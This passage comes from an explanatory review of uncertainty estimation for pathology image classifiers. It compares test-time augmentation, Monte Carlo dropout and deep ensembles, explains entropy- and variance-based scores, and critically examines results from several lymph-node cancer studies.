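Here X₀ is a hidden underlying image, T_β is a transformation such as a rotation with settings β, and *e* is noise. The user chooses a prior distribution for β and *e*. For example, a fetal brain can point in any direction, so every rotation angle is equally likely. For classification, the model assumes that X and X₀ have the same label.

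A single prediction from X could depend on the orientation and noise that this scan happened to have. Wang and colleagues therefore draw values of β and *e* from the priors, reverse their effects on X to get a candidate for X₀, and run the candidate through the network. After many repetitions, they measure uncertainty from the labels that the candidates received:

H = −Σ pₘ ln pₘ

where pₘ is the share of candidates with label *m*. If all fifty copies of a patch get the label "tumour", H is 0. If forty get "tumour" and ten get "healthy", it is 0.50, and an even split gives the maximum for two labels, 0.69.

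In the MRI experiments, Monte Carlo dropout gave high uncertainty mostly along the borders of the outlined brain, and low uncertainty to some large regions that the network had outlined wrongly. Test-time augmentation marked more of those regions as uncertain and produced fewer confident errors. This is good evidence that the test-time augmentation score helps to find errors, but it doesn't establish that the score measures noise or ambiguity in the image.

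The theory also has a gap here, because it draws the noise from a prior instead of inferring it from the image. Subtracting a new random draw from a noisy image makes it noisier on average. So, at least for noise, the candidates are further distortions of the image the scanner recorded rather than reconstructions of the clean image.

### What the spread responds to

The spread of the scores measures how sensitive the network is to the chosen alterations, which is not the same as aleatoric uncertainty. If a network has learned to ignore every alteration in the recipe, so that s(Tₖ(x)) = s(x) for all of them, the fifty scores for any patch are identical and the spread is zero, even when the patch is ambiguous or the answer is wrong.

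These invented scores show three ways in which spread and error can come apart:

| Patch | Scores of four copies | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histiocytes that the network mistakes for tumour | 0.95, 0.96, 0.94, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Metastasis that H&E barely shows | 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Clear tumour, with a network sensitive to pale staining | 0.97, 0.55, 0.92, 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

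The network confidently misclassifies the histiocytes, with almost no spread. The metastasis also has almost no spread despite real aleatoric uncertainty, although its average of 0.50 does reflect that uncertainty. The clear tumour has the largest spread even though the network classifies it correctly.

Training with the same alterations that the test uses should therefore reduce what the test can find. Wang and colleagues' MRI results fit this. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, the overlap between the network's outline and the expert's. For each of six networks, test-time augmentation raised the score by less if training had included the alterations. For one fetal-brain network, the gain was 1.4 percentage points without them and 0.95 with them. All six still gained something, so training with the alterations had not made the networks completely insensitive to them. In *Better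 Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) likewise write that the technique improves accuracy because it "exploits a model's lack of invariance".

In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested whether the spread from test-time augmentation reflects aleatoric uncertainty. They trained networks to outline objects in artificial images and street scenes, and lung nodules in CT scans. An aleatoric spread should be high where human annotators disagree or where the researchers had deliberately made the labels ambiguous, while an epistemic spread should be higher for images unlike the training set. The spread from test-time augmentation behaved much like that from ensembles and dropout, and often detected unfamiliar images better than dropout did. Kahl and colleagues conclude that test-time augmentation is best suited to estimating epistemic uncertainty.

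Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separated less cleanly on real images. For the lung nodules, measures meant to be epistemic often also matched the annotators' disagreement. None of the images showed tissue under a microscope, so the experiment does not show what the spread of a tissue classifier's predictions would track. But it makes the aleatoric label hard to defend as a general rule, and the invariance argument applies to any classifier.

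### Colour and scanner differences

Random colour changes imitate some of the differences in staining and scanners between hospitals, but they test the network only within the ranges the user chose.

This example uses a brightness range of 0.65 to 1.35 and assumes, for simplicity, that all training slides were equally bright. If a new scanner's images are 0.7 times as bright as those slides, the network may classify them well because it trained on copies this dark. But about 40% of the new images' altered copies will be darker than anything in training, so the spread of predictions may rise even for easy patches. If the scanner's images are only half as bright as the training slides, their copies range from 0.325 to 0.675 times the slides' brightness, and about 93% are darker than anything in training. The network might respond erratically to these copies, which would reveal a problem, or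 it might give them all the same wrong answer.

The augmentation recipe doesn't reproduce some differences between hospitals, such as thicker sections or stronger image compression. The alterations also don't change the type of tissue in the image. Every copy of a fat necrosis patch still shows fat necrosis, so a network that never trained on this healing tissue can classify all fifty copies as tumour.

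A wider range of alterations would cover more scanners but also produce copies that no laboratory would make, and disagreement among predictions on those copies is weak evidence of uncertainty about the original patch. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists the effect of different alterations on the uncertainty estimate as a major open question.

### When averaging turns right answers into wrong ones

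The copies can change the classifier's answer as well as give an uncertainty score, and the new answer is sometimes wrong. Shanmugam and colleagues averaged the predictions for 30 copies of each photograph, made from every combination of two flips, five crops and three scales. With ResNet18 on ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 69.4% to 71.0%, but a little over a third of the labels that changed were wrong afterwards.

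The harm depended on what distinguished each class. On a collection of flower photographs, averaging helped most with roses, probably because a crop still shows the texture of their petals. It did the most harm with bougainvilleas, which have a distinctive white stamen that a crop can cut off. Tissue patches carry a similar risk, because enlarging one by 1.2 within the same frame pushes about 31% of its area out of view, which may include its only tumour cells.

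Test-time augmentation did far more harm in a test on small medical images. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, trained four kinds of classifier on each of three collections, including PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue patches in nine classes. Averaging predictions over 50 altered copies of each image reduced accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations. On PathMNIST, ResNet18 fell from 87.0% to 55.4%. Accuracy was even lower with a single altered copy, and adding more copies recovered only part of the loss. Random errors would have largely cancelled out in the average, so the altered copies must have pushed the network towards the same mistakes.

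Medeiros attributes this mainly to batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales each layer's values using averages stored during training. The networks had trained only on unaltered images, so the stored averages did not fit the altered copies. A follow-up test gave this explanation mixed support. Recalculating the averages from altered images removed most of the loss for ResNet18 on blood cells but worsened the results on PathMNIST.

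The images were also only 28 pixels on each side, so rotating one by up to 15 degrees or cropping it changes a large share of its pixels. The small image size may matter more than the training, since Wang and colleagues' networks gained from test-time augmentation even when trained without alterations, although they were outlining structures in larger images. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues used the same alterations in training and testing, and found that averaging slightly improved their tumour classifier. The collapse on PathMNIST is therefore a poor guide to results on full-size patches with the same alterations in training and testing, but it is a strong reason to check accuracy on labelled patches before using the average.

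A laboratory can also avoid the problem by keeping the classifier's answer for the unaltered patch and using the copies only for the uncertainty score. Including the original among the copies is a weaker safeguard. In Medeiros's test, it helped greatly with one altered copy but much less with ten or more, because the altered copies then outweighed the original in the average.

### Choosing the alterations

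Several methods replace the plain average or the random choice of alterations. Shanmugam and colleagues use labelled images to learn a weight for each alteration, or for each combination of alteration and class. For one network on the flower photographs, the plain average raised accuracy from 90.3% to 90.5%, while the learned weights raised it to 92.6%. On ImageNet the weights were hardly better than the plain average. The class-specific version works best with few classes and plenty of labelled examples, so it would suit a classifier that only separates tumour from healthy tissue. Kim, Kim and Kim, in *Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation*, choose alterations for each image separately, using an extra module that predicts the classifier's loss after each one.

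Both methods aim to improve accuracy, which can conflict with finding errors. An alteration that reveals a fragile prediction is likely to have a high predicted loss, so a method that favours low losses may discard the disagreement that would have warned of an error. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead designed their alterations to estimate uncertainty. They use mixup, which blends the test image with other images, to distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. Mixup breaks the rule that an alteration must preserve the diagnosis, because a blend of tumour and healthy tissue has no single correct label.

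The choice of alterations appears to be little studied for tissue images. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues suggested in 2022 that other alterations might suit uncertainty estimation better than those they had reused from training. Medeiros compared geometric changes (flips, small rotations and crops) with intensity changes (brightness, contrast and blur) on small images. The intensity changes generally reduced accuracy less. With 25 copies of each blood-cell image, ResNet18 reached 90.1% accuracy with intensity changes, 88.1% with geometric changes and 85.4% with both, compared with 95.7% without any. Because this comparison concerns accuracy, it does not show which family is better at exposing errors. It also groups exact flips with small rotations and crops, so it gives no reason to avoid the eight exact views of a patch.

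### Why it works on a locked commercial classifier

Hospitals typically use commercial classifiers that they cannot retrain or modify. Deep ensembles require training more networks, and Monte Carlo dropout requires access to the network's internal units. Test-time augmentation requires neither, because the user only submits altered images and reads the results. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues consider this one of its main advantages.

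The product must accept altered images, which may be difficult if it only takes whole slides directly from a scanner. If it returns only the label "tumour" or "healthy", without a softmax score, the laboratory can still count the labels across the copies and apply Wang and colleagues' formula.

A locked product also hides information that would help interpret the result. Its software might standardise the colours of every image before classification, which would undo much of the recolouring and shrink the spread. The vendor may not disclose which alterations the network was trained on, so a low spread could mean either that the answer is dependable or that the network has learned to ignore those changes. The laboratory can find out how informative the score is only by testing it on its own slides with known diagnoses.

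## How are several predictions turned into one uncertainty score?

Dropout passes, separately trained networks and altered copies all leave the laboratory with the same kind of result, a list of tumour scores for one patch. To rank patches by uncertainty, it has to reduce each list to a single number. Write s₁ to s_M for the scores, whichever method produced them, and *m* for their average. Several of the formulas also use entropy, calculated this time from a score *p* instead of from shares of labels:

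H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The maximum is again 0.693 (ln 2), when *p* is 0.5.

### Two patches with the same average

Suppose five networks all give Patch A a tumour score of 0.5, but give Patch B scores of 0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.5. Both patches' scores average 0.5.

| Score | Formula | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | the larger of m and 1 − m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
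| Predictive entropy | H(m) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Sample mean uncertainty | 1 − 2(m − 0.5)² | 1 | 1 |
| Expected entropy | average of H(sᵢ) | 0.693 | 0.297 |
| Sample variance | average of (sᵢ − m)² | 0 | 0.162 |
| Mutual information | H(m) − average of H(sᵢ) | 0 | 0.396 |

The first three scores are mean-based. They depend only on *m*, so they are the same for Patch A and Patch B. Maximum confidence is high for safe patches, and subtracting it from 1 gives an uncertainty score. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues introduced sample mean uncertainty, which applies their single-network baseline formula to the average.

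Sample variance and mutual information are spread-based scores. Four of Patch B's scores lie 0.45 from the average and the fifth equals it, so the variance is 4 × 0.45² / 5 = 0.162. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the individual predictions. Scores of 0.05 and 0.95 each have an entropy of 0.1985, so the expected entropy is (4 × 0.1985 + 0.693) / 5 = 0.297 and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.297 = 0.396. For Patch A the two entropies are equal, so the mutual information is zero. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that this happens whenever all the predictions are identical, however uncertain each one is.

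Expected entropy fits neither group. It depends on the individual predictions, but disagreement between confident networks lowers it.

Mutual information also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each prediction to the mean prediction. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Fort and colleagues used to compare networks. Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* that this equality holds for any set of predictions, including those from non-Bayesian methods.

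Conventions vary between papers. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a paper on brain scans, divides the squared deviations by M − 1 instead of M, which would make Patch B's variance 0.2025. It also uses logarithms to base 2, so its maximum entropy is 1. Neither choice changes how the patches rank if every patch has the same number of predictions.

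Scores based on the average prediction and scores based on the spread of predictions often agree, because the average limits the spread. If m is the average predicted probability of one of two classes, the variance cannot exceed m(1 − m), and the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy H(m). A patch with an average of 0.95 therefore has a variance of at most 0.0475, while a patch with an average of 0.5 can have a variance of up to 0.25.

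### Why every mean-based score gives the same ranking

With two classes, a mean-based score depends only on *d*, the distance between *m* and 0.5. Maximum confidence is 0.5 + *d*, and sample mean uncertainty is 1 − 2*d*². Predictive entropy is the same for *m* and 1 − *m*, and its slope, ln((1 − *m*)/*m*), is negative for every *m* above 0.5, so it also falls as *d* grows.

| Average m | 1 − maximum confidence | Predictive entropy | Sample mean uncertainty |
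|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.595 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The columns use different scales but rank the patches in the same order. AUROC for misprediction detection and the accuracy-reject curve depend only on that order and on which predictions are wrong, so each must be the same for all three scores. Mehrtens and colleagues state this equivalence for confidence and entropy and report a single set of figures for both.

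The scores are equivalent only if they use the same average. Some software averages the networks' raw outputs before the softmax instead of their softmax scores, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that this shifts the confidence. For example, softmax tumour scores of 0.999 and 0.3 average to 0.65, but averaging the raw outputs and then applying the softmax gives 0.95.

With three or more classes, maximum confidence and entropy can rank patches differently. Suppose the average scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one patch, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. The first patch is more uncertain by maximum confidence, but the second is more uncertain by entropy, at 0.95 against 0.69.

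### A discrepancy in the Swedish results

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues tested these scores on Dutch patches from the CAMELYON16 test slides and on patches from a Swedish hospital. These are the AUROCs for misprediction detection with a deep ensemble and a cut-off of 0.5:

| Score | Dutch patches | Swedish patches |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean uncertainty | 0.818 | 0.791 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.818 | 0.766 |
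| Sample variance | 0.824 | 0.768 |
| Mutual information | 0.828 | 0.769 |
| Single-network baseline | 0.798 | 0.779 |

The classifier had two classes, so the first two rows should match in both columns. They match on the Dutch patches for all nine combinations of three methods and three cut-offs, but on the Swedish patches sample mean uncertainty does better in all nine, by 0.024 to 0.034. The printed formulas cannot produce these differences from the same predictions and labels.

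This undermines one of the paper's main findings, that sample mean uncertainty was the only score to beat the baseline at every cut-off on the Swedish patches. Entropy and sample mean uncertainty should either both have beaten the baseline or both have fallen below it, depending on which figures are right, so sample mean uncertainty is not uniquely robust to domain shift.

The other rows hint at the cause. For deep ensembles and test-time augmentation, entropy, variance and mutual information rank in the same order on the Swedish patches as on the Dutch ones at every cut-off. Perhaps those three scores came from one set of Swedish predictions and sample mean uncertainty from another. This is a guess, but if the baseline also came from the second set, its apparent lead over the three established scores would be unreliable.

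The paper also gives the range of sample mean uncertainty as 0 to 1, although the printed formula produces values from 0.5 to 1. Replacing the factor of 2 with 4 would give the stated range without changing the ranking. The difference could matter only where a calculation uses the value itself, as in the separate attempt to improve the classifier by combining uncertainty with the softmax score.

### How noisy is a spread from five predictions?

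A spread is harder to estimate than an average. If the predictions are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the typical error of a sample variance, as a share of the true variance, is

√(2 / (M − 1))

If the predictions for a patch are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of their sample variance is 71% of the true variance with five predictions, 47% with ten and 20% with fifty. If one patch has twice the true variance of another, five predictions per patch will rank the two wrongly about 26% of the time, and fifty about 1% of the time.

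Tumour scores often bunch near 0 or 1, where the normal approximation is poor and the error can be larger. For example, if one training run in ten produces a network that gives a patch 0.9, and the other nine produce networks that give it 0.05, all five members of an ensemble will give it 0.05 with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. Every spread-based score will then be zero. The typical error of the variance for this patch is 123%. Mean-based scores are also affected, because the ensemble's average will usually be 0.05 when the long-run average is 0.135.

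Mutual information is also too low on average when there are few predictions. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) analyse this bias in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* and correct for it with the jackknife, which recalculates the score with each prediction left out in turn and uses the change to estimate the bias. For Patch B, the correction raises mutual information from 0.396 to 0.477, but it does this by raising the predictive entropy to 0.775, which is above the maximum possible for two classes. They warn that the correction is only approximate when there are few predictions.

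They also prove that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of expected entropy and mutual information. Take a patch with an average tumour score of 0.02 and a predictive entropy of 0.098. With five networks, mutual information is highest if four give 0 and the fifth gives 0.1, but it is still only 0.033, about half the expected entropy of 0.065. With fifty networks, one could give 1 and the rest 0, making the entire 0.098 mutual information. On confident patches, the split between expected entropy and mutual information therefore depends partly on the number of networks in the ensemble.

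Extra dropout passes reduce the random error but cannot correct the underestimate that comes from correlation between passes.

### Which kind of score finds errors better?

Mean-based scores have a theoretical advantage. If *m* were the true probability of tumour for every patch, the chance of a wrong answer at a cut-off of 0.5 would be the smaller of *m* and 1 − *m*. This is a mean-based score, and no other score could rank errors better. Patches A and B would each have a 50% chance of error, so a laboratory would have equal reason to send either to a pathologist. Spread can help only where the mean is misleading and disagreement between the predictions indicates this.

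Mehrtens and colleagues compared confidence with variance in an appendix. They trained models on slides from three Dutch centres, then tested them on other slides from those centres and on slides from two centres with different scanners. Seven methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and test-time augmentation, made several predictions per patch. Confidence gave a larger area under the accuracy-reject curve than variance in 19 of the 21 combinations of method and test set, and tied with it in the other two.

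Most of the gaps were below 0.01. The two exceptions, both at one of the unfamiliar centres, were 0.020 for test-time augmentation and 0.023 for an ensemble that used it. Noise from having few predictions probably does not explain these larger gaps, because the deep ensemble lost at most 0.004 with only five networks, while test-time augmentation used ten copies of each image. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend confidence, partly because it also works with a single network.

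The 21 comparisons share slides and networks, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be. They also leave out mutual information, which did slightly better than entropy on Pocevičiūtė and colleagues' Dutch patches. On tissue, the choice between the two kinds of score seems to make little difference to error detection, and the mean-based scores are simpler.

The choice between spread-based scores probably matters even less. When the spread is small, mutual information is approximately the variance divided by 2m(1 − m), where m is the mean score, so it gives more weight to disagreement near 0 or 1. The scores 0.4 and 0.6 have the same variance as 0.75 and 0.95, but the mutual information is 0.020 for the first pair and 0.042 for the second. In practice the rankings are similar. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information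 with the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and found Kendall's τ between 0.85 and 0.98. A τ of 0.85 means that the two scores put about 92% of pairs in the same order.

### Does mutual information measure epistemic uncertainty?

Many papers treat predictive entropy as the total uncertainty, expected entropy as the aleatoric part and mutual information as the epistemic part. Under this interpretation, Patch A's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric and more than half of Patch B's is epistemic. *nnMIL* (2025), a framework for classifying pathology slides, uses this split. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses mutual information between five networks to decide which images to withhold from automatic triage, but treats it as a measure of disagreement and only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

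Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance. A common way to represent knowing nothing is to treat every tumour score from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With logarithms to base 2, mutual information is then only 0.28 out of a possible 1, and expected entropy is 0.72. Mutual information reaches 1 only if half of the predictions are exactly 0 and the other half exactly 1, but such a set rules out every score in between, so it represents some knowledge.

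Gillis and Trappenberg note that, in practice, mutual information stays low when networks disagree without being confident. If two networks give a patch probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 for the same class, they predict opposite labels, yet their mutual information is only 0.046 nats, about 7% of the maximum.

Wimmer and colleagues also trained classifiers on increasingly large portions of two image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. In three of four cases, expected entropy, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, started high and fell as the training data grew. Aleatoric uncertainty should not fall with more data, so expected entropy also included some uncertainty caused by limited training data.

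A different objection is that defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove can contradict the mutual information formula, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In a pathology version of the proof, a laboratory might train only on sentinel nodes, which contain no information about whether a certain pattern in previously operated armpits is tumour or healing. For an ideal Bayesian classifier that assigns the two equal probability, the mutual information for that pattern is 0.693. The formula therefore counts the uncertainty as epistemic, but it stays at 0.693 however many sentinel nodes the laboratory adds. One correctly labelled armpit slide could reduce it to zero.

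In real ensembles, disagreement also depends on how the networks are trained. Young shows that it can shrink to zero while the ideal mutual information stays well above zero. Tchokponhoue and colleagues deliberately train five pathology networks to agree with each other, which they prove lowers an upper bound on the mutual information. Low mutual information from such an ensemble may therefore reflect the training objective more than any knowledge about the slide. Tchokponhoue and colleagues use predictive entropy to flag uncertain slides.

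Mistakes that all the predictions share are the most serious problem for error detection. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) divides the average distance between the predictions and a reference prediction into the mutual information and a "systematic gap" between the average prediction and the reference. If five networks all give a patch of histiocytes a tumour score of 0.95 and the reference score is 0.05, the mutual information is 0 and the systematic gap is 2.65. The laboratory cannot calculate that gap without a pathologist's label.

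Several replacements for the entropy split address some of these objections. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a split based on variance:

m(1 − m) = average of sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + variance of the sᵢ

For Patch B this gives 0.25 = 0.088 + 0.162. The paper reports that the split avoids the formal defects Wimmer and colleagues identified. Gillis and Trappenberg also describe measures that compare the predictions with each other instead of with their average. These respond more strongly to disagreement, but the version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence can become extremely large if one network gives a class a score near zero.

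Scores based on disagreement between predictions are not always the best at detecting unfamiliar images, even though their epistemic interpretation suggests they should be. Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles and dropout networks on seven of ten classes and tested whether the scores could identify images from the other three. Expected entropy often did this better than mutual information. Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of reducing several predictions to one score on ImageNet, and the best for detecting corrupted photographs was often not based on disagreement. Their strongest multi-prediction method used one network with several output layers. When they replaced its best score with the one from the entropy split, its performance fell to that of an ordinary single network.

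## Which method best finds errors on tissue patches?

Deep ensembles have the best overall record of finding errors on tissue patches, but they usually beat the softmax score of a single network by a few hundredths of AUROC, and in some tests they do not beat it. Test-time augmentation comes close to ensembles in some tests and does worse than the single network in others. Monte Carlo dropout varies the most, from slightly better than the single network to little better than guessing.

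Most of the direct evidence comes from three studies that trained their own networks on tissue patches. All three look for breast cancer in lymph nodes and use CAMELYON slides, so they overlap a good deal, and their results may not carry over to other organs.

### A familiar hospital, a new hospital and a new organ

In *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020) trained and validated a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, on 372 slides from six hospitals. They cut the slides into patches of 512 by 512 pixels. For Monte Carlo dropout, they put one dropout layer with a rate of 0.5 before the network's last layer and ran 50 passes. Their ensemble had five networks. They did not evaluate test-time augmentation.

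The researchers tested the network on three sets of lymph node slides. The first was the 129 official test slides of CAMELYON16, from two hospitals that had also supplied training slides. The second was 135 slides from a hospital that was absent from training. The third was 81 slides from yet another hospital, with metastases from colon cancer instead of breast cancer. The last three columns give the AUROC for misprediction detection:

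| Test slides | Accuracy of single network | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, familiar hospitals | 90.5% | 0.826 | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| Breast cancer, new hospital | 94.3% | 0.777 | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Colon cancer, new hospital | 79.0% | 0.767 | 0.772 | 0.786 |

Both methods beat the single network on all three sets. They tied at the familiar hospitals, but the ensemble did clearly better at the new hospital. Every method had a lower AUROC on colon cancer than at the familiar hospitals, which fits the researchers' hypothesis that errors are easier to find on images that resemble the training set.

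The gains look less secure on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged patches really are errors. At the familiar hospitals, it was 0.357 for the single network, 0.353 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.356 for the ensemble. According to the paper's text, both methods improved both measures on all three sets, but its numbers for the familiar hospitals contradict this. On the other two sets, both methods improved this second measure by 0.011 to 0.025.

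The ensemble had a bigger advantage in calibration. It cut the expected calibration error from 4.9% to 2.1% at the familiar hospitals, from 2.1% to 0.6% at the new one and from 11.8% to 7.5% on colon cancer. Monte Carlo dropout lowered the calibration error slightly at the familiar hospitals, to 4.6%, but raised it to 2.6% at the new one and 13.3% on colon cancer. Even the ensemble was badly overconfident on colon cancer, so a laboratory could not rely on its confidence scores there.

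Thagaard and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty score could distinguish a different kind of cancer, using tumour patches of squamous cell carcinoma from lymph nodes of patients with head and neck cancer, from the ordinary patches from the new hospital. The AUROC was 0.641 for the single network, 0.598 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.732 for the ensemble. Mixup, which blends images and their labels during training, did best, at 0.863. But it was worse than the single network at finding errors at the familiar hospitals (0.791) and on colon cancer (0.715), so doing well at detecting an unfamiliar cancer did not guarantee good error detection.

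The study reports its figures without confidence intervals and does not indicate that training was repeated. Monte Carlo dropout's gain on colon cancer was only 0.005, which could easily disappear with retraining. The researchers describe the method's benefits as minimal and attribute this to its being "a too weak ensemble". They tried several ways of implementing it in early experiments and saw no difference. They consider the deep ensemble decent at finding errors but none of the methods sufficient.

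### All three methods on Dutch and Swedish patches

In a 2022 paper, Pocevičiūtė and colleagues compared all three methods on pathology classification, which to their knowledge no one had done before. They trained five ResNet18 networks on 270 slides from CAMELYON16. The Dutch test patches came from the same 129 slides that Thagaard and colleagues had used for their familiar hospitals. The Swedish set had 39,354 patches from 114 slides. In both sets, half the patches were tumour and half were healthy tissue, whereas most patches on a real slide are healthy.

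The recipe for Monte Carlo dropout was also the same as in the earlier study, and the ensemble used all five networks. The researchers calculated misprediction AUROC at three cut-offs for calling a patch tumour. With mutual information as the uncertainty score for the three methods, the Dutch patches gave these results:

| Cut-off | Accuracy | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Test-time augmentation |
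|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.5% | 0.723 | 0.571 | 0.770 | 0.757 |
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 0.798 | 0.626 | 0.828 | 0.816 |
| 0.9 | 87.5% | 0.879 | 0.655 | 0.886 | 0.879 |

The ensemble came first at every cut-off and test-time augmentation came second, though test-time augmentation only tied with the single network at 0.9. The order was the same for the other three uncertainty scores. Monte Carlo dropout did far worse than the single network for every score and cut-off. Thagaard and colleagues had measured 0.840 with the same dropout recipe on the same slides, so the cause must be some other difference between the two studies, such as the network or its training.

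The Swedish results are harder to interpret because of the mismatch between sample mean uncertainty and entropy described earlier. At a cut-off of 0.5, the single network had an AUROC of 0.779. The ensemble and test-time augmentation were either slightly better or slightly worse, depending on which figures are right. Monte Carlo dropout was much worse either way, at 0.622 or 0.588.

The Swedish patches were also a mild test, since the network classified 91.8% of them correctly, slightly more than the 91.4% for the Dutch ones. The methods still performed worse on them, which is somewhat discouraging. The researchers had expected the softmax score to decline most with the change of hospital, but it declined least.

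The abstract states that the uncertainty estimates detected "between 70 and 90% of the mispredictions". This range matches the AUROC values of the better methods, but AUROC does not measure the share of errors detected. That share depends on how many patches a laboratory reviews, and the paper does not report it.

### Why errors were easier to find when accuracy was lower

The single network's AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.879 as the cut-off went from 0.1 to 0.9, while its accuracy fell. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues suggest that uncertainty estimation may help weaker classifiers more, but the network was the same at every cut-off, and there is a simpler explanation.

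The single network's uncertainty score is highest at a tumour score of 0.5, wherever the cut-off lies. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 relabels every patch with a score in between from tumour to healthy. Accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points, so most of these patches must have been tumour and became errors. Many of these errors had scores near 0.5, so their high uncertainty makes them easy to find. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 corrected more labels than it made wrong among patches with scores between 0.1 and 0.5. The remaining errors were mainly confident ones, which are hard to find with any method that relies on the softmax score.

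An AUROC for misprediction detection means little unless the classification cut-off and accuracy are reported with it, because a laboratory could raise the AUROC of its uncertainty score simply by choosing a worse cut-off.

The same shift in labels may explain another result that the researchers present as a benefit of uncertainty. They combined the uncertainty *u* with the tumour score *s* of a single network:

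f = ((u/P)¹⁰ + s¹⁰)^(1/10)

Here P is the 99th percentile of the uncertainties in the data, which puts *u* on roughly the same scale as *s*. With such a high power, *f* is almost exactly the larger of the two terms. A patch therefore counts as tumour if either its tumour score or its uncertainty is high.

This combination hardly improved the classifier. With entropy as the uncertainty measure, the AUROC for separating tumour from healthy tissue on the Dutch patches rose from 0.975 to 0.980 for the ensemble and 0.977 for test-time augmentation, but fell to 0.924 for Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers put more weight on the shape of the accuracy curve. On both the Dutch and Swedish patches, accuracy stayed high over a much broader range of cut-offs with *f* than with the ordinary tumour score. That would be useful to a hospital that does not know the best cut-off for its own slides.

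Much of this flatness may come from the formula alone. Suppose that *u* is entropy, that P is its maximum of 0.693, and that the average prediction is close to the single network's score. Cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.75 on *f* then correspond to cut-offs of about 0.11 and 0.21 on the tumour score. A wide range on the new scale therefore covers a narrow range on the old one, close to 0.1, which was the most accurate of the three cut-offs in the table. The entropy of one network would stretch the scale in the same way without extra passes.

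### Lobular carcinoma

About 70% of breast cancers are ductal carcinomas and roughly 10% are lobular. Lobular cancer infiltrates tissue in less obvious patterns, which makes it harder for pathologists to see too. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues used it to stand for any subtype that is scarce in the training slides. They built two test sets from the Swedish slides, one with 3,480 lobular tumour patches and one with 3,480 ductal ones, and added the same 3,480 healthy patches to both. They left out Monte Carlo dropout and used sample mean uncertainty for the other two methods. At a cut-off of 0.5 they obtained these AUROCs for misprediction detection:

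| Subtype | Accuracy | Single network | Deep ensemble | Test-time augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal | 93.9% | 0.829 | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| Lobular | 82.3% | 0.663 | 0.678 | 0.669 |

The healthy patches are the same in both sets, so the network makes the same false alarms in each. The gap in accuracy therefore comes from about 800 additional tumour patches that it missed in the lobular set, nearly a quarter of the tumour patches there. An AUROC of 0.663 means that it missed many of them with high confidence. At a cut-off of 0.1, the most accurate of the three, the AUROC was only 0.574 for the single network, 0.593 for the ensemble and 0.581 for test-time augmentation.

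For a laboratory, this is probably the most worrying result in the study. Uncertainty was least effective at finding errors on lobular cancer, which the network also classified worst, and neither method made up more than a small part of the difference. The lobular patches came from only 14 slides, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a fall from 0.83 to 0.66 is large enough that some drop would probably remain even if the estimate were well off.

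### Five centres and three scanners

Mehrtens and colleagues ran the broadest patch-level comparison. They used the 50 CAMELYON17 slides with tumour outlines, which come from five Dutch centres and three types of scanner. They trained every method five times, which neither of the other studies reports doing. They also took more care over Monte Carlo dropout, placing a dropout layer after each block of layers in their ResNet-34 and using an automated search to choose the position and the rate of 0.3. They noted that a dropout layer only before the last layer, the design in the earlier studies, had brought no improvement. Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation each made ten predictions per patch, and the ensemble had five networks.

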